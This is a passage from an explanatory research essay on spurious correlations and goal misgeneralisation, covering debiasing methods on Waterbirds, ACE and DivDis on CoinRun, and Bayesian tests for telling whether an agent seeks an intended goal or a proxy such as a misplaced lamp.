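| Refitting the last layer and choosing settings | ProME | 93.1% |
| Every training image | Group DRO | 91.4% |

XRM trains two networks on different halves of the data and uses the confident mistakes each makes on the other half. ExMap clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each decision. Neural classification trees, Garg and colleagues' own method, send images the network gets wrong to a "hard" branch, which remains part of the final classifier. The hard branches collected 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land.

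DFR and AFR refit only the last layer of a trained network. DFR uses a separate set of images balanced by group, while AFR gives more weight to images with a high loss. This can work because, according to *HSFM* (2026), the failure often comes from the decision rule rather than from missing features. The maze agents whose networks tracked the cheese had a similar fault.

ProME first splits the training images by how much more each resembles its own class than the other class, without using group labels. It then refits the last layer on group-labelled images. Four versions of the first step scored between 69% and 81% before refitting and between 90% and 92% after it. Because refitting removed nearly all the differences between them, ProME's high score is weak evidence that its way of inferring groups works.

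#### Choosing the settings

Just Train Twice requires choosing how long to train the first classifier and how many times to repeat the training examples it gets wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set of 1,199 images with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below that of ordinary training with well-chosen settings. The same change lowered the worst-group accuracy of a similar method, Learning from Failure, from 78.0% to 44.1%.

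The method needs only a few labels. It still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, but dropped to 76.0% with about half that number. Labelling 119 buildings would take an afternoon, but people would record the lamp's position only if they already suspected that it mattered.

Researchers still use group labels this way. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) ranks its results among methods that use validation group labels. Garg and colleagues do without group labels. They group validation images by the branches of their own tree and check the lowest accuracy among those groups. ExMap's 92.5% suggests that group labels may no longer be necessary for a high score on Waterbirds.

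These methods may not work as well on an unknown correlation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary classifier on birds with the backgrounds removed, and its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% (*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*). Several methods score higher with the backgrounds left in. The researchers suggest this may be a sign of overfitting to the benchmark, but those methods could also be better at recognizing the birds themselves. Most methods also scored notably lower when *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest group.

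### Five exceptions or none

Suppose a lamp-seeking agent gets stuck in 20 of the 995 ordinary buildings and fails in all five exceptions, where the lamp hangs away from the exit. Exceptions make up 20% of its 25 failures but only 0.5% of all the buildings. If its designers retrain it with each failed building repeated 50 times, the new set has 2,225 entries, including 250 exceptions, and α rises from 0.005 to 0.11.

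In the cheese mazes, an α of about 0.1 was enough for ordinary randomization to teach the intended goal. The comparison is optimistic, because the 250 entries are copies of only five buildings, which an agent might memorise. Still, nobody had to know about the lamp, and anyone investigating has 25 buildings to inspect instead of 1,000.

Now suppose the lamp hangs over the exit in all 1,000 buildings. The agent still gets stuck in 20 of them, and the method collects those for retraining. The retrained agent reaches lamps more reliably, but α stays at zero. The list of failures doesn't show that the important cases, buildings where the lamp is away from the exit, are missing.

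Two studies have tested this on images by removing the exceptions from the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Study | Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roder and Schweighofer | Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
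| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Just Train Twice | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found a much larger drop for DFR than Liu, Liu and colleagues did, so the exact figures depend on the set-up. But every method in the table loses accuracy, and in Roder and Schweighofer's tests three established remedies did worse than ordinary training.

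Roder and Schweighofer's own method scored about 92% when the training data contained no exceptions. People marked which patches contained the bird in 287 images, and a network learned to find the bird in the rest. The method then cuts out the birds, fills the holes in the backgrounds, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, which creates the missing exceptions. SupER, the method of Liu, Liu and colleagues, instead gives the word "bird" to CLIP, the model that matches images with text, and uses CLIP's response to separate the bird from its surroundings. Both methods work because a person specified what the task is about. Neither would obviously help if the misleading cue were on the bird itself.

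### Why the training data can't settle it

Liu, Liu and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why outside information is needed. In it, the training set contains only waterbirds on water, labelled 0, and landbirds on land, labelled 1. A classifier trained on these images should learn to recognise the birds. If the task were instead to classify backgrounds, the images and labels would be exactly the same, but relying on the background would be correct.

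Exceptions don't always remove the ambiguity. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that we can restate with 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits, each with one of two shapes, one of two colours, and a label.

| What matches the label | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6,375 |
| Shape only | 1,125 |
| Colour only | 2,125 |
| Neither | 375 |

These counts could arise if shape determines the label, 25% of the labels are wrong, and someone then coloured the digits to match the label in 80% of the first half of the pictures and 90% of the second half. They could also arise if colour determines the label, 15% of the labels are wrong, and someone then chose shapes to match the label in 80% of the first half and 70% of the second.

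Both histories give the same table. The pooled pictures and labels don't show which history produced them, so any classifier learned from them alone will generalise badly in at least one case. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such dataset, another process would produce the same data but make different features the reliable ones.

They also built both datasets, one with shape as the true feature and one with colour. On new pictures, EIIL scored 67.2% when shape was the true feature and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1%, and a method that knew which half each picture came from scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Knowing the halves makes it possible to identify the true feature, because only that feature is equally reliable in both.

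Label-free methods can still succeed under the theorem, but only if an assumption holds, such as that networks learn the spurious feature first. This assumption often holds for backgrounds, but it can't be confirmed from the same data.

A correct reward removes some of the ambiguity in the blue lamp example, because going to the exit is the only goal that explains the rewards in all 1,000 buildings. But if the reward check is wrong in a few buildings, the five exceptions could look like more of its errors.

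#### Which information helps

Group labels are not the only way out. Lin and colleagues prove that other information about each example, such as when or where someone collected it, can be enough. Let Z be this information, Y the label, and ρ(Z) a way of dividing the examples according to Z. Writing H(Y | X) for the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known, they require that

- H(Y | true features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | true features) for every such division, and
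- H(Y | spurious feature) − H(Y | spurious feature, ρ(Z)) is above some positive amount for at least one division, for each spurious feature.

Z must add no information about the label beyond what the true features provide, but it must separate examples where a spurious feature is more reliable from those where it is less reliable. Given some technical assumptions, their method identifies the true features if both conditions hold and can fail if either doesn't. EIIL violates the first condition because it can use the label when dividing the examples.

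In one test, a model had to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. With ordinary training, it scored 47.6% in the worst test setting. Adding one annotation other than gender left the score at 47.6%, while adding seven such annotations, including whether the person wore glasses, raised it to 67.3%. Extra annotations helped only if they were related to gender, the spurious feature.

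World generators could easily supply information like this, since a program can record the prompt template, model version and sampling settings used for each world. Suppose one version places the lamp over the exit in 99.9% of buildings and another does so in 95%. The lamp's reliability then varies between versions while the exit's does not, and a learning method could use that difference even if nobody had noticed the lamp. Changing a video model's guidance scale might serve the same purpose, because it can strengthen or weaken a correlation. But if every version uses the same code to place the lamp, the records won't help.

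### Getting a model to name the feature

A list of failed buildings is more useful if we know what they have in common. A sparse autoencoder might be able to identify this. It is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a list of features, most of them zero for any given image. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis that researchers can test by intervening in the model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found meaningful features in several kinds of model, and the features remained useful on images unlike those in training.

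Finding meaningful features in a classifier is easier than identifying the harmful one. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a classifier's activity into concepts and uses gradients, which measure how small changes affect the output, to identify the biased ones. Correcting for these raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, without group labels or retraining. The method evidently found something relevant, but much of the problem remained. The remaining errors could come from identifying the wrong concepts or from correcting the right ones too weakly, so the score doesn't measure how often the method identifies the right feature.

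*Mind the Tail* (2026) uses sparse concepts to choose a smaller training set. Exceptions made up 18.8% of its selection, compared with less than 10% for other methods. Choosing images at random in the same group proportions raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%, still below the concept-based selection. Selecting by concept therefore helped both by including more exceptions and by including more informative images within each group.

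A vision-language model could describe the feature, but it may have the same bias. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that CLIP's training strengthens links between objects and their usual surroundings. When Roder and Schweighofer had models classify Waterbirds without training on it, CLIP scored 31.5% in the worst group. Qwen3-VL, a newer model from Alibaba, scored 70.6% even with a prompt to ignore the background. These scores measure classification, though, and a model misled by a background might still describe it correctly.

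The wording of the task also matters. When Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced "dog" with "animal" in the CLIP prompt for a set of dog pictures, SupER's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 4.8 points. A designer might likewise get different results by describing the blue lamp task as "get to the way out" instead of "go through the exit door".

An automatic audit can also flag the wrong group. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) scores predefined groups by how much information they provide. On Waterbirds, its score was weakest for landbirds on land, which the classifier got right 97.3% of the time, but accuracy was lowest for waterbirds on land, at 56.5%. A reviewer who followed the score would have started with the group that had the fewest errors. Cues with no everyday name, such as the green colour channel that misled the yellow-line agents, would be even harder for a language model to propose.

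### From pictures to agents

A classifier gives one answer per picture, and its training data includes the correct answer. An agent may make hundreds of choices in a building before it receives any reward. Regret can identify the buildings where the agent did badly, but it measures the whole attempt, so it doesn't show which choice went wrong.

Just Train Twice stops the first classifier early, while it still relies on the background. But an agent stopped early fails mostly because it still lacks basic skills. If a half-trained agent gets stuck in 300 ordinary buildings and fails in the five exceptions, the exceptions make up only 1.6% of its failures. Waiting until the agent is competent would be better, provided it hasn't memorised the exceptions by then.

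Repeating the failures also teaches an agent less than it teaches a classifier. Each time a classifier gets a waterbird on land wrong, training supplies the correct label. An agent that walks to the misplaced lamp 50 times gets zero reward each time, which is evidence against the lamp but doesn't show that the exit is the goal. To learn that, the agent has to reach the exit by chance or by exploring, or someone has to provide a demonstration.

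An agent's behaviour also determines what data it collects. Recordings of an agent that seeks the lamp end at the lamp and may never show the exit, so designers would have to save the failed worlds as well. If procedural code generated a world, saving the random seed is enough to rebuild it. But a learned world model generates much of a building as the agent moves, so a second agent that takes a different route may find the exit somewhere else.

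As an agent improves, it fails in different worlds, so the list may need updating. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with a fixed list, 88.6% when they updated it after every 50 passes through the data, 72.1% after every 20, and 77.1% after every 10. Frequent updates may cause training to correct one kind of mistake and then switch to another.

That warning may not apply to agents. Prioritized level replay keeps updating its list of high-regret worlds, and in the cheese mazes it often taught the intended goal where randomization failed. It is the closest reinforcement-learning counterpart to Just Train Twice, but it keeps drawing new mazes, while Just Train Twice uses a fixed set of images on Waterbirds. For robots that learn from demonstrations, the closest method is Cupid, which traced failures at pulling books to particular recordings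 so that researchers could rebalance them.

CoinRun would allow a more direct test. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 training levels have a misplaced coin, and an agent completes 98% of the ordinary levels but misses every misplaced coin. It would fail 1,960 ordinary levels and all 2,000 with a misplaced coin, so about half of its failures would be levels with a misplaced coin. Real agents bump into some misplaced coins on their way past, which would lower that share. An experimenter could measure that share by checking where the coin was in each failed level, then train a second agent with the failed levels repeated.

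## ACE on CoinRun: test worlds that separate the intended goal from its proxies

When every CoinRun training level has the coin at the far right, a list of failed levels isn't enough to tell which goal the agent has learned. Levels with the coin elsewhere can be used to find out, even if the agent gets no reward in them. Aligned AI and its collaborators used such levels to change a CoinRun agent's goal with a single human choice. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, call the method ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation).

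### Two accounts of the same reward

The researchers first trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, as Langosco and colleagues had. This gave them examples of moments with and without a reward. Each example contained two successive frames, which showed movement, and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action.

The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward. It moved mainly to the right and saved the first 50 steps of each level, at most 2,500 steps in all.

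ACE compared the new recordings with the earlier examples and produced two reward functions (rules for scoring what happens in the game) that both fit the training levels. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other getting the coin. A person chooses between them by looking at two pictures, each showing a moment that one of the functions scores highly, and picking the one that shows success. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

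The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent to maximise the average of the two rules, without a human choosing between them. They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels where the coin had been moved. Their baseline was a simple program that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
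| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the baseline by less than 4 points, probably because it was better at avoiding monsters and holes. The ACE agent beat the baseline by about 16 points. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels can't explain these gaps. But the ACE agent, unlike the standard agent, also had extra practice in levels with moved coins. This practice amounted to only 0.05% of the original training, so it is unlikely to explain much of the gain. Training another copy in those levels with the "reach the end" rule would have shown whether it did. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The researchers didn't train an agent with the true reward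 on moved coins, so it is unclear how many of those misses came from poor skills and how many from a goal that was still partly wrong.

Kahn (2023) reports in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many unrewarded levels. The company hoped that an agent would eventually work out the right objective in the first unfamiliar level it met. One level might be enough to reveal that the two rules disagree, but it can't show which is right, because a level without rewards is consistent with both. To choose for itself, an agent would need another source of information about what people want.

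### DivDis: predictors that disagree on new data

Armstrong and colleagues called ACE proprietary and did not publish the algorithm in 2023, but a similar method was already public. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which trains one neural network with several output branches, or heads. Every head must predict the training labels correctly. Training also pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting to be statistically independent.

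For two heads with answers a and b, the method reduces their mutual information:

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

This is the average of the PMI measure that compared keys with doors. It is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help in guessing the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well. If one head answered "success" whenever the agent stood under a lamp, and the other answered "success" whenever it didn't, they would disagree every time, but both would be relying on the lamp.

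Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the labelled pictures always showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, but the unlabelled pictures mixed birds and backgrounds. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training and 26.5% for Just Train Twice. Training two separate networks and keeping the better one reached only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background.

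After training, someone has to choose a head. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, and ask a person to label the top few. They used 16 labels by default, but in a test with pairs of pictures, one was enough. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at maps of the image regions each head relies on.

### How often the rules disagree

Both methods depend on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples where the candidate rules give different answers. It resembles α but describes the unlabelled data instead of the training worlds. Two independent heads that each output "yes" half the time disagree on half the examples, so DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50%.

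*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of ACE for yes-or-no classifiers that needs only a minimum mix rate. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures of agents in buildings, and the designer sets the minimum at 10%. The method finds the 50 pictures where the first head leans most towards "no" and the second towards "yes", and another 50 where they lean the other way. It trains both heads to be more confident in those answers, then selects again. The training doesn't push the heads to disagree on the other 900 pictures.

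The researchers tested mix rates from 10% to 100% on six sets of images or text. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true rate was 10% and worse as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above and poorly at lower rates. DivDis did best at 50%, as expected. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also finds that such methods are highly sensitive to the data distribution.

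If only five of the 1,000 pictures show a lamp away from the exit, requiring the heads to disagree on at least 10% of pictures forces them to disagree on at least 95 where the lamp and exit rules agree. The heads may then learn a difference that corresponds to neither goal. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the mix rate without labels by comparing how well the method fits held-out data at different settings.

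The 50 CoinRun levels were favourable in this respect because Armstrong and colleagues knew about the coin problem and generated levels that moved the coin. A company that didn't know about such a problem could record unlabelled data wherever it planned to use the agent, and the exceptions would appear in the data if they were common there.

### Testing which goal an agent follows

ACE produces rival accounts of the reward, and then trains an agent on one of them. A developer who already has a trained agent can use the same idea to find out which goal it follows:

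1. List the goals that would explain the agent's behaviour in training.
2. Generate worlds in which those goals call for different behaviour.
3. Run the agent and record what it does.
4. Raise the probability of the goals that predicted this behaviour, lower the others, and repeat with worlds that separate the goals still in contention.

Watching the agent in additional ordinary worlds can't replace the second step. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. An observer and the AI both know exactly how each treatment affects patients. Doctors want to use the AI on patients whose blood pressure is being controlled by another drug. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen, but the AI would prefer the first treatment for these patients under one model and the second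 treatment under the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, its preference for the second treatment could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice an agent might make under a new condition, and this is more likely when that condition was already common in training. If an agent trained in buildings where the lamp nearly always hung over the exit, a lamp elsewhere was rare, so the developer has to move the lamp and see where the agent goes.

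Disagreement between the candidate goals is a better guide for choosing test worlds than the agent's hesitation. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that classifiers that have learned a spurious feature are confident in the cases they get wrong, so a search for uncertain cases misses the most informative ones. A lamp-seeking agent would likewise walk to a misplaced lamp without hesitating.

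### The blue lamp and Bayes' rule

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that an agent seeks the exit or the blue lamp. The developer builds test worlds with the two in different places, and assumes that either kind of agent goes to the wrong one 10% of the time by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each test:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | lamp-seeker) / P(observation | exit-seeker)

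If the agent goes to the lamp, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so the odds that it is a lamp-seeker rise from even to 9 to 1. A second visit to the lamp makes them 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%, and a third makes them 729 to 1, or 99.9%. A visit to the exit divides the odds by 9, so the odds depend only on how many more visits one destination has had than the other. If the assumptions are right, one destination gets three visits ahead after an average of 3.7 worlds.

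The next table gives the lead needed for 99% confidence at other error rates.

| Chance of a mistake | Odds multiplied by | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 |
| 5% | 19 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 6 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 12 |

Starting with more doubt doesn't raise the required lead much. With a 10% mistake rate, a developer who initially gives the lamp only a 1% chance would need a lead of five visits instead of three.

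In an ordinary building with the lamp over the exit, both kinds of agent go to the same place, so the ratio is 1. The odds don't change, however many such buildings the developer tests. If the developer drew buildings at random from the original generator, where α is 0.005, they would need 600 on average to get three with the lamp and exit apart.

The calculation treats mistakes in different worlds as independent. If all the test buildings share a floor plan that hides the exit behind a pillar, an exit-seeker could go to the lamp three times for the same reason. The developer should vary the floor plan and swap the positions of the lamp and exit. Some agents will go to neither, which Brown and Young recorded as a separate outcome in their mazes. This is useful because an agent that wanders may simply have lost its skills.

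An agent's goal may also be a mixture. Brown and Young's scores allow for this, because the chance of an agent choosing object A over object B depends on the difference between their scores, s:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

With a difference of 2, the agent would choose A about 88% of the time. A developer who assigned the agent to one of two categories would probably conclude that it seeks A, and be surprised by the other 12% of its choices.

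### Whether a generator can make the test worlds

In a hand-coded world, a developer can move the lamp by changing its coordinates. A learned world model has no such coordinates, but it can accept instructions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe how a typed instruction can change the weather or add an object in Genie 3 while a world is running, and Genie 4 also accepts live instructions. A developer could start two copies of a building from the same picture, tell the model to move the lamp in one, and see whether the agent's destination changes.

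The generator may not produce the test worlds the developer requested. Video models often fail to generate rare combinations, and a model that has learned to put exits under lamps might move the exit along with the lamp. Suppose this happens in half the test worlds and nobody notices. An exit-seeker then goes to the lamp in 50% of worlds instead of 10%, because the exit is often there. It has a one in eight chance of going to the lamp three times in a row, and if it did, the developer would wrongly conclude with 99.9% confidence that it seeks lamps. A developer who knew about the problem but couldn't tell which worlds were faulty would multiply the odds by only 1.8 for each visit to the lamp, and would need eight in a row to reach 99% confidence. A single visit to the exit's intended location would divide the odds by five.

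The generator may also move the lamp correctly but change something else. Hadsell and colleagues acknowledge that details in Genie 4's worlds can drift, and some sample prompts on the product page suggest that users have to guard against unwanted additions. One asks for exactly two axolotls and ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!" If moving the lamp also brightens the corridor, the agent may be responding to the brightness.

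One safeguard is to make harmless edits for comparison, such as moving a plant. If the agent changes direction as often when the plant moves as when the lamp does, the lamp is not the cause. Running the same building several times unedited would show how much the agent's route varies anyway. It may also be easier to edit the opening picture than the world as it runs, since a person can check the picture before the test starts, but this works only for things visible in the picture.

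Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind in Genie 3 or Genie 4.

### Goals that are not on the list

Bayes' rule compares only the goals someone has listed. If the agent seeks blue things in general, moving the lamp will still produce 99.9% confidence that it seeks the lamp. The mistake would show up later, when the agent walked to a blue recycling bin. Changing the lamp's colour, brightness and height one at a time would help narrow down the goal, but the developer has to think of each change too.

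Abdel Sadek and colleagues had trouble defining a proxy for Keys and Chests, where the agent collects more keys than it can use, so they measured the average number of keys it carried instead. Since the distinguishing mazes had at most three chests within reach, carrying more than three keys suggested that the agent valued keys too highly. This measure was enough to separate the failure from a lack of skill, but it doesn't predict exactly what the agent will do.

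Brown and Young combined four colours and six shapes into 24 objects and tested every pair, so they didn't have to write a list of goals. Each agent played 27,600 mazes while software recorded which object it reached. They found that training an agent to seek one feature could change how much it valued another feature it had never been trained to seek, so a list based only on the training goal would have missed some preferences. However, their test covers only colour and shape, and the number of pairs grows quickly as features are added.

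ACE and DivDis generate candidates automatically, which could help with features that have no name. But the number of heads limits how many candidates they can find, and some features are much harder to find than others. Lee and colleagues tried DivDis on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, the best head for handwritten digits was 99.4% accurate on new combinations, while the best for photographs of objects was 53.4% accurate, barely better than guessing. A network trained to use those photographs reached 68.7%. If the photographs had been the intended feature, none of the four heads would have been a good choice.

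### Which goal was intended

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for a situation in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not outside it. Even a perfect test world can show only what the agent does, not which goal its designers intended. If an agent goes to the lamp, its designers might have wanted it to find lamps. Stopping the opponent's paddle in Pong likewise revealed which cue the agents used but not whether they should use it.

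In ACE, a person supplies the missing information by choosing between two pictures. The choice is easy for coins and walls. It would be harder if the test showed an agent leaving through the nearest window when the exit is locked, because the designers may never have decided whether leaving that way counts.

The prudent agent pursues both goals instead of choosing between them, which works when the goals are compatible. An agent in a building can visit the lamp and then the exit, though this takes longer. An agent handling an order can't both cancel and keep it, so averaging the two goals wouldn't help. A language model with the task description could also choose between the goals, unless it shares the generator's associations or the description is vague.

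### How many human judgements

After training on 100,000 levels, ACE needed one choice between two pictures. Looking at each of those levels for ten seconds would take a person about 278 hours. The reviewer might well notice that the coin was always at the right, but still wouldn't know whether the agent had learned to go right.

The saving depends on choosing the right examples to judge. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to pick the best of N heads:

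m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

Here δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong head, and Δ is the difference in accuracy between the best head and the next best. With two heads and δ at 1%, the formula gives 15 labels for a set of buildings where the lamp is misplaced 90% of the time. For the original buildings, where it is misplaced 0.5% of the time, the formula gives about 480,000 labels. This is a cautious bound, and 919 random buildings would have a 99% chance of including at least one with a misplaced lamp. If the person instead labels a building where the heads disagree, one label could be enough.

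One world can separate the exit from every proxy on a list, so a longer list need not require many more human judgements. Suppose a developer lists 20 proxies, including the lamp, the brightest spot and the end of the corridor, and considers each as likely as the exit to be the agent's goal. In a building where the exit is away from all 20, a visit to the exit is evidence against all of them. With a 10% mistake rate, four such visits in a row raise the probability that the agent seeks the exit to 99.7%. A person would have to check four buildings and confirm that the exit is the intended goal. If the agent went somewhere else, the developer would need more worlds to find out which proxy it followed.

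These buildings are also the hardest for a generative model to make, since they break 20 familiar associations at once. Someone may have to reject many attempts for every usable one. If one in ten is usable, getting four would take about 40 checks, still far fewer than 1,000.

The developer can reuse the checked buildings as long as they stay out of the training set. Each new agent needs its own test, because agents trained in the same worlds can learn different proxies, as happened in the yellow-line mazes. Software can run the test and record where the agent goes, so nobody has to look at the buildings again. Reuse is harder in a learned world model, where a new agent may see parts of the building that nobody has checked.
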